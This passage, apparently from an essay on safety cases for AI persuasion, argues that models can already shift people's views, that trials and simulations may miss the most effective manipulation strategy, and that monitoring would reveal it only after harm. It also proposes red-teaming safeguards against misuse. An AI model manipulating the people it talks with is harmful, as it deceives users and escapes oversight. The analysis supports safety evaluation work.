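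The case against such a claim starts with the fact that models can already change people's minds in one conversation. A developer can therefore claim only that this ability doesn't become dangerous with weeks of contact, better instructions and a carefully chosen victim. Trials can't ethically test the most dangerous combination of those conditions. Simulations may miss the most effective strategy, and monitoring would reveal that only after people had been manipulated.

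The staged test could support a narrow claim, for example that a particular model, using the five strategies that looked best, moves ordinary adults by less than 0.1 SD in a month. That could justify lighter precautions for a product whose users are similar to the participants, but it wouldn't justify dropping the safeguards against deliberate misuse. To address misuse, a developer would do better to show that its safeguards stop people from using the model to manipulate others, which it can test by hiring people to try.
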